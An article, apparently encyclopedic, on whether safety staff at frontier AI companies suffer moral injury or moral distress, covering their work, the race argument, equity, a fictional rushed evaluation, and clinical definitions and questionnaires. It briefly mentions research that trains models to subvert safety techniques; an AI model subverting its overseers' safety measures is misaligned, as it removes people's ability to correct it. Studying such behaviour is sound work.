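# Moral Injury and Complicity among Safety Staff at Frontier AI Companies

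## Safety staff at frontier AI companies and the conflict they face

Safety staff at frontier AI companies work to find, measure or reduce the harm that their employer's AI models may do. Some of them think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of those think that their own employer is making one more likely. People in this position may feel complicit, or partly responsible for a wrong committed mainly by others. They may also feel torn between loyalty and conscience, or uneasy about keeping quiet. It is an open question whether this strain should be called "moral injury", a term clinicians first used for the lasting harm soldiers suffer from acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs.

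Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training means running enormous amounts of text and code through a program on many thousands of chips, often for months, and then correcting the program's behaviour until it follows instructions and completes tasks. The company tests the result, sells access to it and starts on a stronger one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model at the time.

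### The work

Evaluators measure a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Preparedness* put the recruit in charge of the "scientific validity" of the company's tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with hacking or with biological and nuclear weapons. The job involves writing test problems that resemble those a real attacker would face, building the automatic grader, checking that last year's tests still work, and advising on the score at which the company should worry. The results go into capability reports and into the "system card" that a company publishes with a new model. Executives rely on these documents "during high-stakes launches", so the evaluator vouches for the evidence and someone more senior decides on the release.

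Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what people intend, and they spend much of their week on experiments. One sample project in Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train a model to subvert the company's safety techniques and test how well it succeeds. The same team examines new models before release and documents their most worrying traits. OpenAI advertised a similar job, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, for someone to build "worst-case demonstrations" of AI going wrong and turn them into repeatable tests. It hoped for applicants already thinking about these problems "night and day".

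Safeguards engineers build the filters and monitors around a model once the public can use it. A typical tool is a classifier, a program that flags dangerous requests. It can miss a request for help with a pathogen or wrongly block a biology student's question. OpenAI's job posting *Data Scientist, Preparedness* asked for someone to track both kinds of error and to "quantify customer impact", so weighing missed harm against customer annoyance is a routine part of the work.

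Policy staff write the internal rules on when a model counts as too dangerous to release, and they deal with governments on subjects such as AI transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that his company supported.

All of this comes from companies' job descriptions and their accounts of themselves. It is good evidence of what the work consists of, but it doesn't show how often launch teams overrule the people who do it.

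### Why an employee may think the employer adds to the danger

The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is openly stated and held by more than a fringe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, as Nolan reported. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent.

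The companies themselves have written much the same. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it expected AI's effects to rival those of the industrial revolution and that "we aren't confident it will go well". Three years later it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires an S-1, a filing that lists the risks to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the listed risks included a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

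An employee who believes this watches the employer train one stronger model after another, and safety work helps to sell those models. In OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the company called reducing these risks "paramount" to its ability to keep deploying models. The stated goal of the team in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* is "safer, more capable base models". The overlap is easiest to see with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product, so fixing that behavior makes it both safer and a better product. In *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI wanted to make severe accidents rarer while preserving agents' ability to act on their own, and the recruit would work closely with the teams that make models more capable.

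Company executives argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though Nolan noted that the consequences can be worse when such a model fails to do so. A worried employee can accept all of this and still object, because safeguards that allow a company to release a model in March instead of September make that model less dangerous but may hasten the next one. Whether the safeguards reduce danger overall depends on how fast the company would have moved without them, which nobody can observe.

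### The race argument

The usual reason for taking the job is the race argument, the claim that a careful company should build dangerous AI because less careful rivals will build it otherwise. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that several rich companies, in more than one country, can build these models, and none can stop the others by quitting. A careful company can, however, affect who is at the front. There it can study dangerous behaviour where it first appears, in models that outsiders cannot inspect. It can develop safeguards that rivals then copy, and it can show legislators that a rule is practicable by already obeying it. If it is ahead when the most dangerous systems arrive, it can use its lead to proceed cautiously, which a company six months behind cannot do. If it withdrew, the world would get the same technology at almost the same date, with fewer careful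 people near it. Since everyone's life is at stake, even a small cut in the probability of disaster would justify the work.

Anthropic has said that its position is not "cognitive dissonance" (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) but "a calculated bet". The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted the passage to mock it.

The argument depends on the careful company adding little speed to the race and behaving more carefully than its rivals when care costs money. Employees who accept the rest of the argument disagree about these two conditions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff as understanding the risks well and yet "locked in a race to get there first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve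 AI.

A month after that reading, Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might hold it longer if progress by January did not satisfy him. Delaying a release by six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training, so this is modest evidence for the second condition. The company also urged the federal government to introduce pauses in training. Amodei had already called for binding rules modelled on those in aviation, with mandatory technical tests for every frontier model. Such rules would weaken the race argument's main premise, since rivals would have to stop as well.

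### Pay, shares and the ways of objecting

Safety work pays well. Advertised salaries for the evaluator, research and data posts at OpenAI and Anthropic start at $295,000 a year, and OpenAI offered up to $500,000 for the agent-safety job. Most of the advertised jobs also come with equity, a stake in the company, usually as stock options (the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now) or restricted stock units (a promise of shares on a future date).

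Employees gain ownership of their shares gradually, on a vesting schedule. In the technology industry, this schedule commonly runs for four years, with a quarter of the grant vesting after the first year and the rest monthly. If a researcher with a $1.2 million grant considers resigning over a moral objection after eighteen months, she can calculate that she would keep 18/48 of it, or $450,000, and give up $750,000.

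The sums can be much larger than that. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) multiplies about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units by the $83 offer price, which gives an average of $43.9 million per employee. That average does not subtract what option holders still have to pay for their shares, and it is a poor guide to what someone who joined last year owns.

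Money on this scale can keep employees at a company or let them leave. Insiders could not cash in at once, because billions of shares were still under lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But an employee who has sold enough shares never needs another salary, and on the day of the listing Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. An employee may also stay for the sake of a charity, because Anthropic offers to match donations of equity.

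The standard terms for a troubled employee's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of a failing organisation can leave it (exit) or object from within (voice). Coxon's resignation, which came with a public statement, was exit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies used voice when they signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Loyalty, the attachment that makes people reluctant to leave, strongly influences which option they choose. It gives voice time to work, and voice is most effective when the speaker could credibly leave.

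Two of Hirschman's observations fit safety staff closely. The members of an organisation who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its sharpest critics. Leaving also does not always let people escape the harm an organisation causes. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and a researcher who quits an AI company still lives in the world where it releases its models.

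### An evaluator with nine days

Safety staff face these pressures together in disputes over testing time. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, which had tested GPT-4 for six months, was giving testers days for the newer o3. People involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the moment called for more caution. These complaints come from unnamed insiders, and a short test period is not careless in itself, since automated tests can do in a night what once took people weeks.

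In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed a legal minimum period, ten days at first and perhaps ninety later, before a company's own staff may use a new model for anything except safety tests. One reason to lengthen the period is that problems involving long tasks, memory or many copies of a model working together are hard to find quickly.

Suppose an evaluator works at a fictional AI company. After a hurried launch in the spring, the head of research promised her team six weeks to test the next model. In the autumn, a rival announces a release, her company moves its own date forward, and she gets nine days. The model scores below the company's danger threshold on the short tests, which cover biology and hacking. The long tests, in which copies of the model work together for days on a simulated network, have barely begun. She signs a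 launch form confirming that the testing supports release and writes a worried note in an internal file. The company releases the model that Thursday.

By signing, she takes part in any harm that follows. She has also failed to prevent it, because she could have refused or gone over her manager's head and did neither. Her leaders have let her down by breaking a promise to her when keeping it became expensive. She cannot talk about any of this because she owes the company confidentiality, so when a friend outside asks whether the tests were thorough, she changes the subject.

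In her case all four occur within a fortnight, but they are separate, and small changes to the story remove them one at a time. If she had refused to sign and a colleague had signed instead, she would not have taken part, but the model would still have been released. Without the promise in the spring, she could complain of a bad decision but hardly of betrayal. If the company had published the nine days in its system card, she would have had nothing to hide, but she would still have signed. The remedies also differ. A right to refuse to sign would not address her silence, and a right to talk to a regulator would not restore her trust in the head of research.

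Nobody in the story knows whether the model is dangerous, whereas a soldier who has shot a civilian knows that somebody died. The model may never hurt anyone, in which case the evaluator will have taken part in a gamble that did no harm. Another evaluator with the same nine days and the same clean results from short tests might sign without misgivings and be right to do so.

### The evidence

Very little research concerns safety staff at frontier AI companies, and no known study has measured moral injury among them. Psychologists have measured it in soldiers and health workers, whose work differs from AI safety work in ways that may matter a great deal. Philosophers have debated when a person who contributes to a wrong shares the blame for it, which bears on whether safety staff are complicit but leaves open whether they suffer. Researchers have observed people excusing their own conduct,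 usually in laboratory experiments with small stakes. Contracts and statutes determine what safety staff may disclose, but they don't show what staff would dare to disclose. Interviews and surveys of people who work on AI are more relevant, but they tend to mix safety staff with everyone else.

The most direct evidence comes from public statements by safety staff, made on resigning or while still in the job, and from press reports of particular launches. It is also the most selective, because staff who write long posts about their conscience are not representative of their colleagues. Staff who are content have little reason to write such posts, and those with unvested shares and a confidentiality agreement have good reasons not to.

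## What moral injury and moral distress mean

The term "moral injury" came from the treatment of Vietnam veterans, and "moral distress" from a nursing ethics class. Writers have since applied both to many other kinds of work and now disagree about the boundary between them. Whether either term applies to the evaluator who signed off a model after nine days depends a good deal on whose definition one uses.

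### Betrayal by a leader

For twenty years, Jonathan Shay was the only psychiatrist on a Boston programme for deeply troubled Vietnam veterans. He used the phrase "moral injury" in his 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam*, and *Moral Injury in Elite Sport*, a paper that applies the idea to athletes, traces his formal definition to the book's 2002 sequel. In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) defined it by three parts, all of which must be present: a betrayal of what's right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation.

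His main example comes from Homer's *Iliad*. Agamemnon, who commands the Greek army at Troy, publicly takes the captive woman Briseis from his best fighter, Achilles, who had received her as a prize of honour. Shay likens this to seizing a soldier's Medal of Honor in front of the troops. He argued that Homer's leaders owed their people what a lawyer would now call fiduciary duties, to look after them and put their interests first, and that the betrayal does its damage because the follower had relied on this. Afterwards a veteran may expect harm and humiliation from everyone, and may respond by striking first, avoiding people or deceiving them. Shay thought that living like this wears down a person's character, even one that was sound before the war.

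### One's own acts

In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (2009), the psychologist Brett Litz and six co-authors shifted the focus from leaders' wrongdoing to soldiers' own. They defined potentially morally injurious experiences as perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". The word "potentially" matters because they thought most service members come to terms with most of what they do and see in war.

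A case that Shay heard at a Marine conference illustrates their model. At Fallujah, in Iraq, a Marine sniper was protecting an infantry unit that had lost several men to an enemy sniper. He found the enemy sniper in his scope and saw a baby strapped to the man's front. As he understood the rules of engagement, the shot was lawful, and he thought he owed it to the Marines below. He fired and saw the round land.

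In this model, the event must severely and abruptly contradict what a person expects of himself or of others. Killing a baby does that even when the rules allow it. The sniper must then notice the contradiction, which may happen late. Training and comrades help him make sense of a killing while he is in the unit, but it can stop making sense once he is home with his family. Litz and colleagues use "dissonance" for the clash between what he did and what he believes about right and wrong and about his own goodness.

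The outcome then depends largely on how he explains the act to himself. If he attributes it to one particular war, a moment that has passed and a choice the enemy forced on him, the conflict eases and he fits the memory into a slightly less rigid moral outlook. Or he may decide that he fired because of the kind of man he is, that he would have done it anywhere and that he will always be that man. In the model's terms, this cause is internal, global and stable, and the result is shame. Guilt is about a specific act and tends to make people want to make amends, whereas shame is about the whole self and makes them hide.

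So he withdraws and hides what happened, which cuts him off from the friends, relatives and clergy who might have accepted him anyway. Over time he becomes more convinced that he cannot be forgiven. The memory keeps intruding, and each time it hurts and he avoids people a little more. At worst he ends up isolated and turns to drink, recklessness or self-harm.

Litz and colleagues built a new model because existing theories of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) explained only part of this. In several of those theories, a person learns fear during a threat to life and keeps it going by avoiding reminders, so facing the reminders in safety should reduce the fear. The sniper's trouble is a judgement about himself, and Litz and colleagues doubted that it would fade in the same way.

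Litz (2025) revised the model considerably in *Moral injury*, calling the 2009 version preliminary and faulting it for explaining only the aftermath of people's own acts, although its definition also covered witnessing. He now separates shame-related injury, with symptoms such as "People would hate me if they really knew me", from trust-violation injury, with symptoms such as "I have lost faith in humanity". His examples of events behind the trust-violation kind include betrayal by a leader when the group's safety is at stake and being made by leaders to cover up grave mistakes, which brings back Shay's idea of betrayal by those in authority. In Litz's newer theory, the injury is largely social pain from losing either a place in a group that mattered or the ability to trust it, and it can occur without any threat to life.

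Litz also reserves the term "moral injury" for rare cases in which the symptoms seriously impair someone's functioning. He places it on a continuum that starts with moral frustration, which is mild, common and fleeting, followed by moral distress, which is sharper but not a clinical problem. He considers the science immature. Of 2,569 publications since 2009 with "moral injury" in the title, his laboratory counted 331 that were peer-reviewed empirical studies. Even basic questions remain open, such as whether moral injury involves the body. Shay read the 2009 group as saying that physical arousal plays no part, but he had seen patients whose bodies reacted to a leader's betrayal as if to an assault.

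### Moral distress in nursing

Andrew Jameton, a philosopher who taught nursing students, coined the term "moral distress" in a 1984 textbook. He defined it as knowing the right thing to do while institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to do it. In *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, Jameton (2017) recalled that the idea came from his students, some of them senior nurses, who told him about painful procedures they had to carry out on patients who were past saving. A common example was suctioning the airways of people who had spent weeks on ventilators and would never leave hospital.

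He wanted to distinguish moral distress from a moral dilemma, in which a person can defend either of two courses. Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, illustrate the difference with two nursing-home patients. The family of a 92-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease wants a feeding tube, and the staff think it would only torment him. Both positions are defensible, so this is a dilemma. The other patient, who has dementia, has sent three staff members to the emergency room. His nurses are sure that he needs mild sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, play the problem down. The nurses experience moral distress because they know what they would do but can't do it.

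Jameton also had a practical reason for the term, which VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) recount in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*. He thought that talk of dilemmas softened complaints, and he wanted nurses to be able to say outright that something reprehensible had happened and that other professionals had caused it.

In 2017 Jameton listed the standing objections to his own concept of moral distress. Critics ask whether the feeling is anything more than guilt or regret, whether acting is ever truly impossible, and whether the nurse knows what is right or only firmly believes it. Fourie (2017), in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress?*, describes a broader definition that includes distress from moral uncertainty, where nothing in particular prevents the nurse from acting. Others have broadened the idea of a constraint, including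 Epstein and Delgado, who count fear of losing one's job and self-doubt alongside hospital policy and pressure to cut costs.

Distress may not end when the case does. The ethicists Webster and Baylis gave the name "moral residue" to what people carry with them after seriously compromising themselves or letting others compromise them. In *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* (2009), Epstein and Hamric combined distress and residue in one model. Distress rises while a bad case unfolds and falls when the patient dies or moves on, but not to zero. The next similar case starts from a higher level of distress, with a feeling of "here we go again". After enough of these cases, they suggested, a nurse may go morally numb, object on grounds of conscience, or burn out.

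A nurse can object by calling for an ethics consultation or by writing her dissent in the patient's chart, which Epstein and Delgado rate as less productive. The evaluator's worried note in an internal file is much closer to the chart entry.

### Doctors and burnout

Wendy Dean, a psychiatrist, and Simon Talbot, a surgeon, brought the term "moral injury" from the military into medicine. In *Physicians don’t just suffer burnout. They suffer moral injuries*, Dean and Talbot (2018) objected to the word "burnout", meaning exhaustion, cynicism and falling productivity, because it implies that the doctor lacked resilience. They argued that doctors have plenty of resilience but are worn down by owing loyalty to patients, themselves and employers at once. For example, a doctor refers a patient within her own hospital system, knowing that the equipment elsewhere is better, or orders a test she thinks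 is pointless because she fears a lawsuit. A doctor would recover from any one of these conflicts, but daily repetition makes them "death by a thousand cuts". Mindfulness classes and flexible schedules do not remove the conflicting demands.

Dean and Talbot quote the 2009 definition, but the harm they describe builds up gradually, while Litz and colleagues required a severe and abrupt contradiction. Their doctors seem closer to Jameton's nurses, with moral distress that has built up over years. The article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that these doctors are morally injured rather than morally distressed. It argues more persuasively that a hospital that diagnoses burnout will try to fix the doctor instead of the working conditions.

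### The 2025 spectrum and the diagnostic code

VanderWeele and colleagues tried to organize the competing terms. Their definitions all involve an experience that disrupts or threatens a person's sense of the goodness of oneself, others, institutions or higher powers, or their beliefs about right and wrong. They use "moral trauma" for the whole range, "morally traumatic experience" for the experience itself, and "moral distress" for the distress it causes. They call the distress "moral injury" if it persists, and propose calling it "moral injury disorder" if it also impairs the person's work or relationships, out of proportion to what their culture or religion would expect. The criteria for prolonged grief include a similar clause about culture so that doctors don't diagnose ordinary mourning as a disorder.

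They and Litz therefore draw the line between distress and injury in different places. Suppose a researcher has felt ashamed of her employer for two years but still does good work, sleeps well and sees her friends. She has a moral injury if the test is persistence, but at most moral distress under Litz's test of serious impairment. This difference alone could account for much of the disagreement over how common moral injury is in any profession.

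Their definition is also very wide. It doesn't require a wrongdoer, so it may include a person whose faith collapses after an earthquake, or someone who faced a dilemma with no right answer and came out doubting that there are right answers.

In December 2024 the American Psychiatric Association approved adding the word "moral" to an entry in the DSM-5-TR, the manual that American clinicians use to classify mental disorders. The entry, coded Z65.8, became "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem" in the manual's September 2025 update. Under the new text, moral problems include experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense that they, other people or institutions are good.

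The code lets a clinician record a moral problem as the reason for a patient's visit, and it makes it harder to dismiss such problems as outside a clinician's job. The manual states that the conditions in this group "are not mental disorders". The entry sets no threshold of severity or duration and gives no account of causes. According to Litz, no treatment trial had by then used moral injury as its outcome. Moon and Keefe-Perry (2026), in *Moral orienting systems*, describe the update as recognising moral injury, but the wording that VanderWeele and colleagues quote refers only to "moral problems". A safety researcher whose therapist entered Z65.8 would have a record that she sought help with a moral problem, but no medical finding that her employer had injured her.

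### Four things it is not

*The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* (Fleming, 2026) distinguishes PTSD, which centres on fear after a threat, from moral injury, which centres on the violation of moral expectations. Burnout is exhaustion from work, and it can come from long hours in a job that nobody thinks is wrong. Ordinary guilt concerns a particular act and usually fades once the person has made amends. Fear of catastrophe is about what may happen to everyone, and someone who has never worked on AI can feel it as strongly as an evaluator does.

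A person can have several of these at once. An evaluator who is tired, is frightened about AI and regrets signing one document may say that the job is destroying her, and someone would have to question her carefully to find out whether moral injury is part of her distress.

### The fit with AI safety staff

Safety staff differ from Shay's veterans and Jameton's nurses in ways that make both terms fit them less well. The harm they fear is mostly in the future and may never happen. They chose the job, and it pays well. Few of them can point to a single act as distinct as the sniper's.

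The definitions can apply despite the uncertainty, because none of them requires a victim. Litz and colleagues require a transgression, and exposing the public to a grave risk can count as one even if nobody ever gets hurt. Whether it does depends on what the employee believes. An evaluator who thinks that releasing the model after nine days wrongs the public has already experienced a transgression. A colleague who accepts the race argument and considers nine days the least bad option has not, in her own view. If she still lies awake, it is from uncertainty, which counts as moral distress under the broader definition that Fourie describes but not under Jameton's original one.

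In 2017, Jameton extended the nurses' concept of moral distress to distant harms. He argued that climate change and the environmental impact of intensive treatment ought to weigh on clinicians' judgements about care, and that clinicians might become more distressed as they realised this. He showed that the definition can cover such harms, but acknowledged that he couldn't show these concerns had yet changed how anyone felt at work.

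Uncertain harm does change what happens afterwards. In Litz and colleagues' model, guilt helps the sniper when it moves him to make amends or talk to his peers, but the evaluator has no one to apologise to and no known damage to repair. Her dissonance may also arrive late, since their model allows for acts that seem wrong only on reflection. If the AI model did serious harm three years later, she could come to see signing a form, which hadn't troubled her at the time, as the worst thing she ever did.

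Safety staff choose their jobs and can resign, which weakens the case for moral distress in Jameton's sense, where doing the right thing must be "nearly impossible". But nurses can resign too, and that isn't taken to rule out moral distress. Resigning also would not bring about the six weeks of testing that the evaluator believes is right. Choice and pay may make moral injury worse. In the 2009 model, external explanations ease the conflict, so it may help a drafted soldier to tell himself that the army sent him. A researcher who applied for the job and took the equity has fewer outside causes to blame. This is an inference from the model, and no one has tested it on AI staff.

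The lack of a single act is the most serious difficulty for the stricter definitions. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout*, a review of research on clinicians' distress, describes a critical-care nurse who continues intensive treatment that she has come to think is pointless. She does each task correctly, but each one deepens her sense of taking part in a plan she no longer believes in. A safeguards engineer who spends two years making a filter less annoying to customers, at a company she thinks is moving too fast, is in much the same position. Moon and Keefe-Perry argue that measures built around one event miss this gradual harm. They compare moral injury to a broken bone and the gradual harm to osteoporosis. VanderWeele and colleagues let a series of experiences count, but on the 2009 model the engineer would have trouble naming the event.

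The case in favour rests mainly on betrayal and failure to prevent, because neither requires a catastrophe. Shay requires high stakes but does not mention a bad outcome. When the head of research dropped the promised six weeks, the betrayal was complete that day, whatever the model went on to do. The failure to prevent was likewise complete on the Thursday, when the company released a model that the evaluator thought it had barely tested. Both points depend on her own view of the stakes, and a clinician who thought the danger imaginary would see only a manager changing a schedule.

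The four sources of strain in her story match different definitions:

- Taking part, by signing, falls under "perpetrating" in the 2009 definition and would tend towards shame. The match is loose while the harm is uncertain and her share in it small.
- Failing to prevent is also in the 2009 definition by name. It becomes moral distress in Jameton's sense only if something really stopped her. Had she refused to sign and her manager overruled her, she would be close to his nurses. As it was, she could have left the form blank, and fear for her job counts as a constraint only on the looser view that Epstein and Delgado take.
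- The broken promise is what Shay meant by moral injury, and it belongs with Litz's trust-violation kind. It can turn into self-blame too. Fleming gives "My trust made me complicit" as a thought that can follow a betrayal, and it would come easily to someone who joined a company because of its safety commitments.
- Silence has no definition of its own. Litz's example of leaders who compel someone to cover up grave mistakes comes nearest, but most confidentiality covers ordinary business and hides no mistake. If she believes the public should know about the nine days and her contract forbids her to tell them, that is moral distress.

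Silence may do more harm by hindering recovery than by causing injury itself. In the 2009 model, concealment turns a bad memory into a lasting condition because it keeps away the people who might counter the self-blame. The sniper hides out of shame, but the evaluator has to hide the details whether or not she is ashamed, so a friend, priest or old colleague never learns enough to tell her that she did what she could.

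"Moral distress" is the safer term for most of what these employees face, provided they are fairly sure what should have happened and could not bring it about. "Moral injury" in Shay's sense fits those whose leaders broke a serious promise to them. Litz's current sense requires that a person's life or work has plainly suffered, which cannot be judged from the situation alone.

### Illness or moral judgement

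Some critics think the vocabulary of moral injury does damage. Tanveer Ahmed, who assesses psychiatric claims for workplace injuries, writes in *A popular but unhelpful diagnosis* (2026) that in recent years he has seen more workers, including teachers and corporate managers, whose therapists attribute their troubles to moral injury. Many of these workers don't meet the criteria for PTSD. He worries that not every painful experience at work is an illness, and that treating it as one may leave people without the moral words to make sense of it.

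Scholars friendlier to the concept share part of this worry. Molendijk and colleagues, quoted in Te Brake and Nauta's *Caught between is and ought* (2022), complained that the clinical focus gives sufferers "the status of patients with mental disorders". *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, a review of how the idea developed in the military, traces this focus to the 2009 paper, which moved attention from the broken relationship between soldier and leader that Shay described to damage inside the individual mind. Moon and Keefe-Perry add that guilt and anger at work can be accurate signs that an organisation is failing.

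At an AI company, the label could easily cause an objection about a model to be treated as a health problem. If the evaluator objects to nine days of testing, for example, her manager might kindly refer her to a counsellor. The word "injury" can also mislead by suggesting that somebody did wrong. The evaluator and the head of research disagree about whether nine days was wrong, and her suffering, however real, is not evidence either way.

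Defenders reply that the concept exists to take moral causes seriously. Litz and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they were not arguing for a new diagnosis and did not want to "medicalize or pathologize" moral distress. They objected that clinicians treated veterans' fear but not their shame. Litz now stresses that a patient's self-blame may be accurate, in which case a therapist is wrong to try to talk him out of it. Jameton chose his words to accuse institutions, as did Dean and Talbot. VanderWeele and colleagues concede that a diagnosis could bring stigma, or lead to drug treatment where counselling would work better. They still think that some people's moral struggles stop them from functioning, and that these people need care from chaplains as well as doctors.

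Ahmed's objection is strongest against the wide definitions, which count persistent unease about one's employer as an injury. It is much weaker against Jameton's definition, which requires naming the right action and who prevented it. A company could respond to a complaint in that form by reviewing its launch schedule, without asking about the evaluator's mental health.

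## What studies of soldiers and health workers found

Psychologists study moral injury mainly with questionnaires. They ask people whether something at work violated their moral beliefs, ask about their mental health, and check whether the two are correlated. Most respondents so far have been soldiers and veterans, but studies during the Covid-19 pandemic also surveyed many health workers.

### The Events Scale

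Military researchers published the Moral Injury Events Scale in 2013 after testing it on US Marines who had been in combat. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Two are about other people's wrongdoing, four are about the respondent's own acts and failures to act, and three are about betrayal by leaders, comrades or people outside the military. Researchers usually average the ratings within each group, which gives each person three scores.

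The statements mix events with feelings about them. "I acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values" describes an event, and the next statement is about being troubled by it. Betrayal statements such as "I feel betrayed by leaders who I once trusted" combine the two. If high scorers are also more depressed, part of that result may be circular, because they have already reported feeling bad. Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg (2018) checked for this in *Occupational moral injury and mental health*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Studies whose questionnaires mixed events and feelings showed no stronger links to PTSD than the others did, but there were only twelve studies to compare, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

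The scale is easy to adapt to civilians, and a researcher could reword it for an AI company in an afternoon. Kaplan, Zerach and Levi-Belz (2025), in *The contribution of moral injury to Israeli teachers' mental health difficulties*, used a version for teachers that asks about betrayal by friends and colleagues instead of fellow service members.

### The Outcome Scale

The Moral Injury Outcome Scale measures the consequences. Teams in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Israel built it in three stages, which Litz, Plouffe and colleagues described in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (2022). Earlier questionnaires relied largely on experts' ideas of moral injury, but the teams wanted to start from people who had lived through it.

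They interviewed 72 veterans and serving soldiers, along with 76 clinicians and chaplains. Each soldier described the military experience that went most against their beliefs about right and wrong and still distressed them, and then how their life had changed. The researchers sorted the answers into six domains:

- self-perception, meaning people's sense of who they are and what they are capable of
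- moral thinking, such as judging others with condemnation
- social impacts, including lost trust and a lost sense of belonging
- self-harming or self-sabotaging behaviour
- impairing moral emotions, such as shame, and efforts to avoid them
- beliefs about life's meaning and purpose, including religious belief

The new scale leaves out typical symptoms of PTSD and depression, such as intrusive memories and loss of pleasure, so that it does not simply measure those conditions under another name.

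The teams kept 49 of about 300 candidate statements. Nineteen staff members who knew nothing about moral injury sorted these into the six domains, and the researchers kept the 27 that at least half the sorters placed in the same domain. They added seven of their own, mostly about things a person had lost. In the second stage, 533 Canadian veterans rated the 34 statements. Factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike, pointed to two groups, and the researchers kept seven statements from each.

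| Shame-related | Trust-violation-related |
|---|---|
| "I blame myself" | "I lost trust in others" |
| "I am not the good person I thought I was" | "I have lost faith in humanity" |
| "I have lost pride in myself" | "I am angry all the time" |
| "I feel like I don't deserve a good life" | "I am disgusted by what happened" |
| "People would hate me if they really knew me" | "I have trouble seeing goodness in others" |
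| "I keep myself from having success" | "People don't deserve second chances" |
| "I cannot be honest with other people" | "I no longer believe there is a higher power" |

Respondents think of their worst event and rate each statement for the past month from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so the total runs from 0 to 56. Answers to the 14 statements were consistent with one another, with Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) between 0.85 and 0.90 in every second-stage sample. The two-group structure also fitted new samples from Canada, the United States and Britain acceptably.

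The third stage tested whether scores matched the theory's predictions. Americans who reported a potentially morally injurious event averaged 33.6, while 70 others who reported no such event and answered about some other stressful experience averaged 20.9, a large gap of nearly one standard deviation. In Israel the averages were 14.6 and 6.0, so Israelis who reported such an event scored lower on average than Americans who did not. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores from the same population.

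Total scores also rose with symptoms of PTSD. The correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.73 in the American sample, 0.57 in the Israeli and 0.63 in the Australian. For depression it ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The scale was designed to avoid PTSD symptoms, but correlations this high leave open how much it adds to a PTSD questionnaire. Litz and his co-authors had not yet tested this. Only 18 people took the scale twice, a week apart, and most of their scores rose or fell by up to about nine points.

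### Scoring the evaluator

Suppose the evaluator who signed the launch form after nine days of testing fills in the Events Scale a month later, with its references to the military changed to her company.

| Statement, shortened | Rating | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saw things that were morally wrong | 5 | The company released a barely tested model |
| Is troubled by having witnessed them | 5 | She keeps thinking about that Thursday |
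| Acted against her own moral code | 4 | She signed, though she can see a case for signing |
| Is troubled by having done so | 5 | She wishes she had left the form blank |
| Violated her morals by failing to act | 5 | She did not go over her manager's head |
| Is troubled by that failure | 5 | She thinks it might have worked |
| Feels betrayed by leaders | 6 | The head of research had promised six weeks |
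| Feels betrayed by colleagues | 2 | Most of her team shared her worries |
| Feels betrayed by people outside | 1 | She had expected nothing of them |

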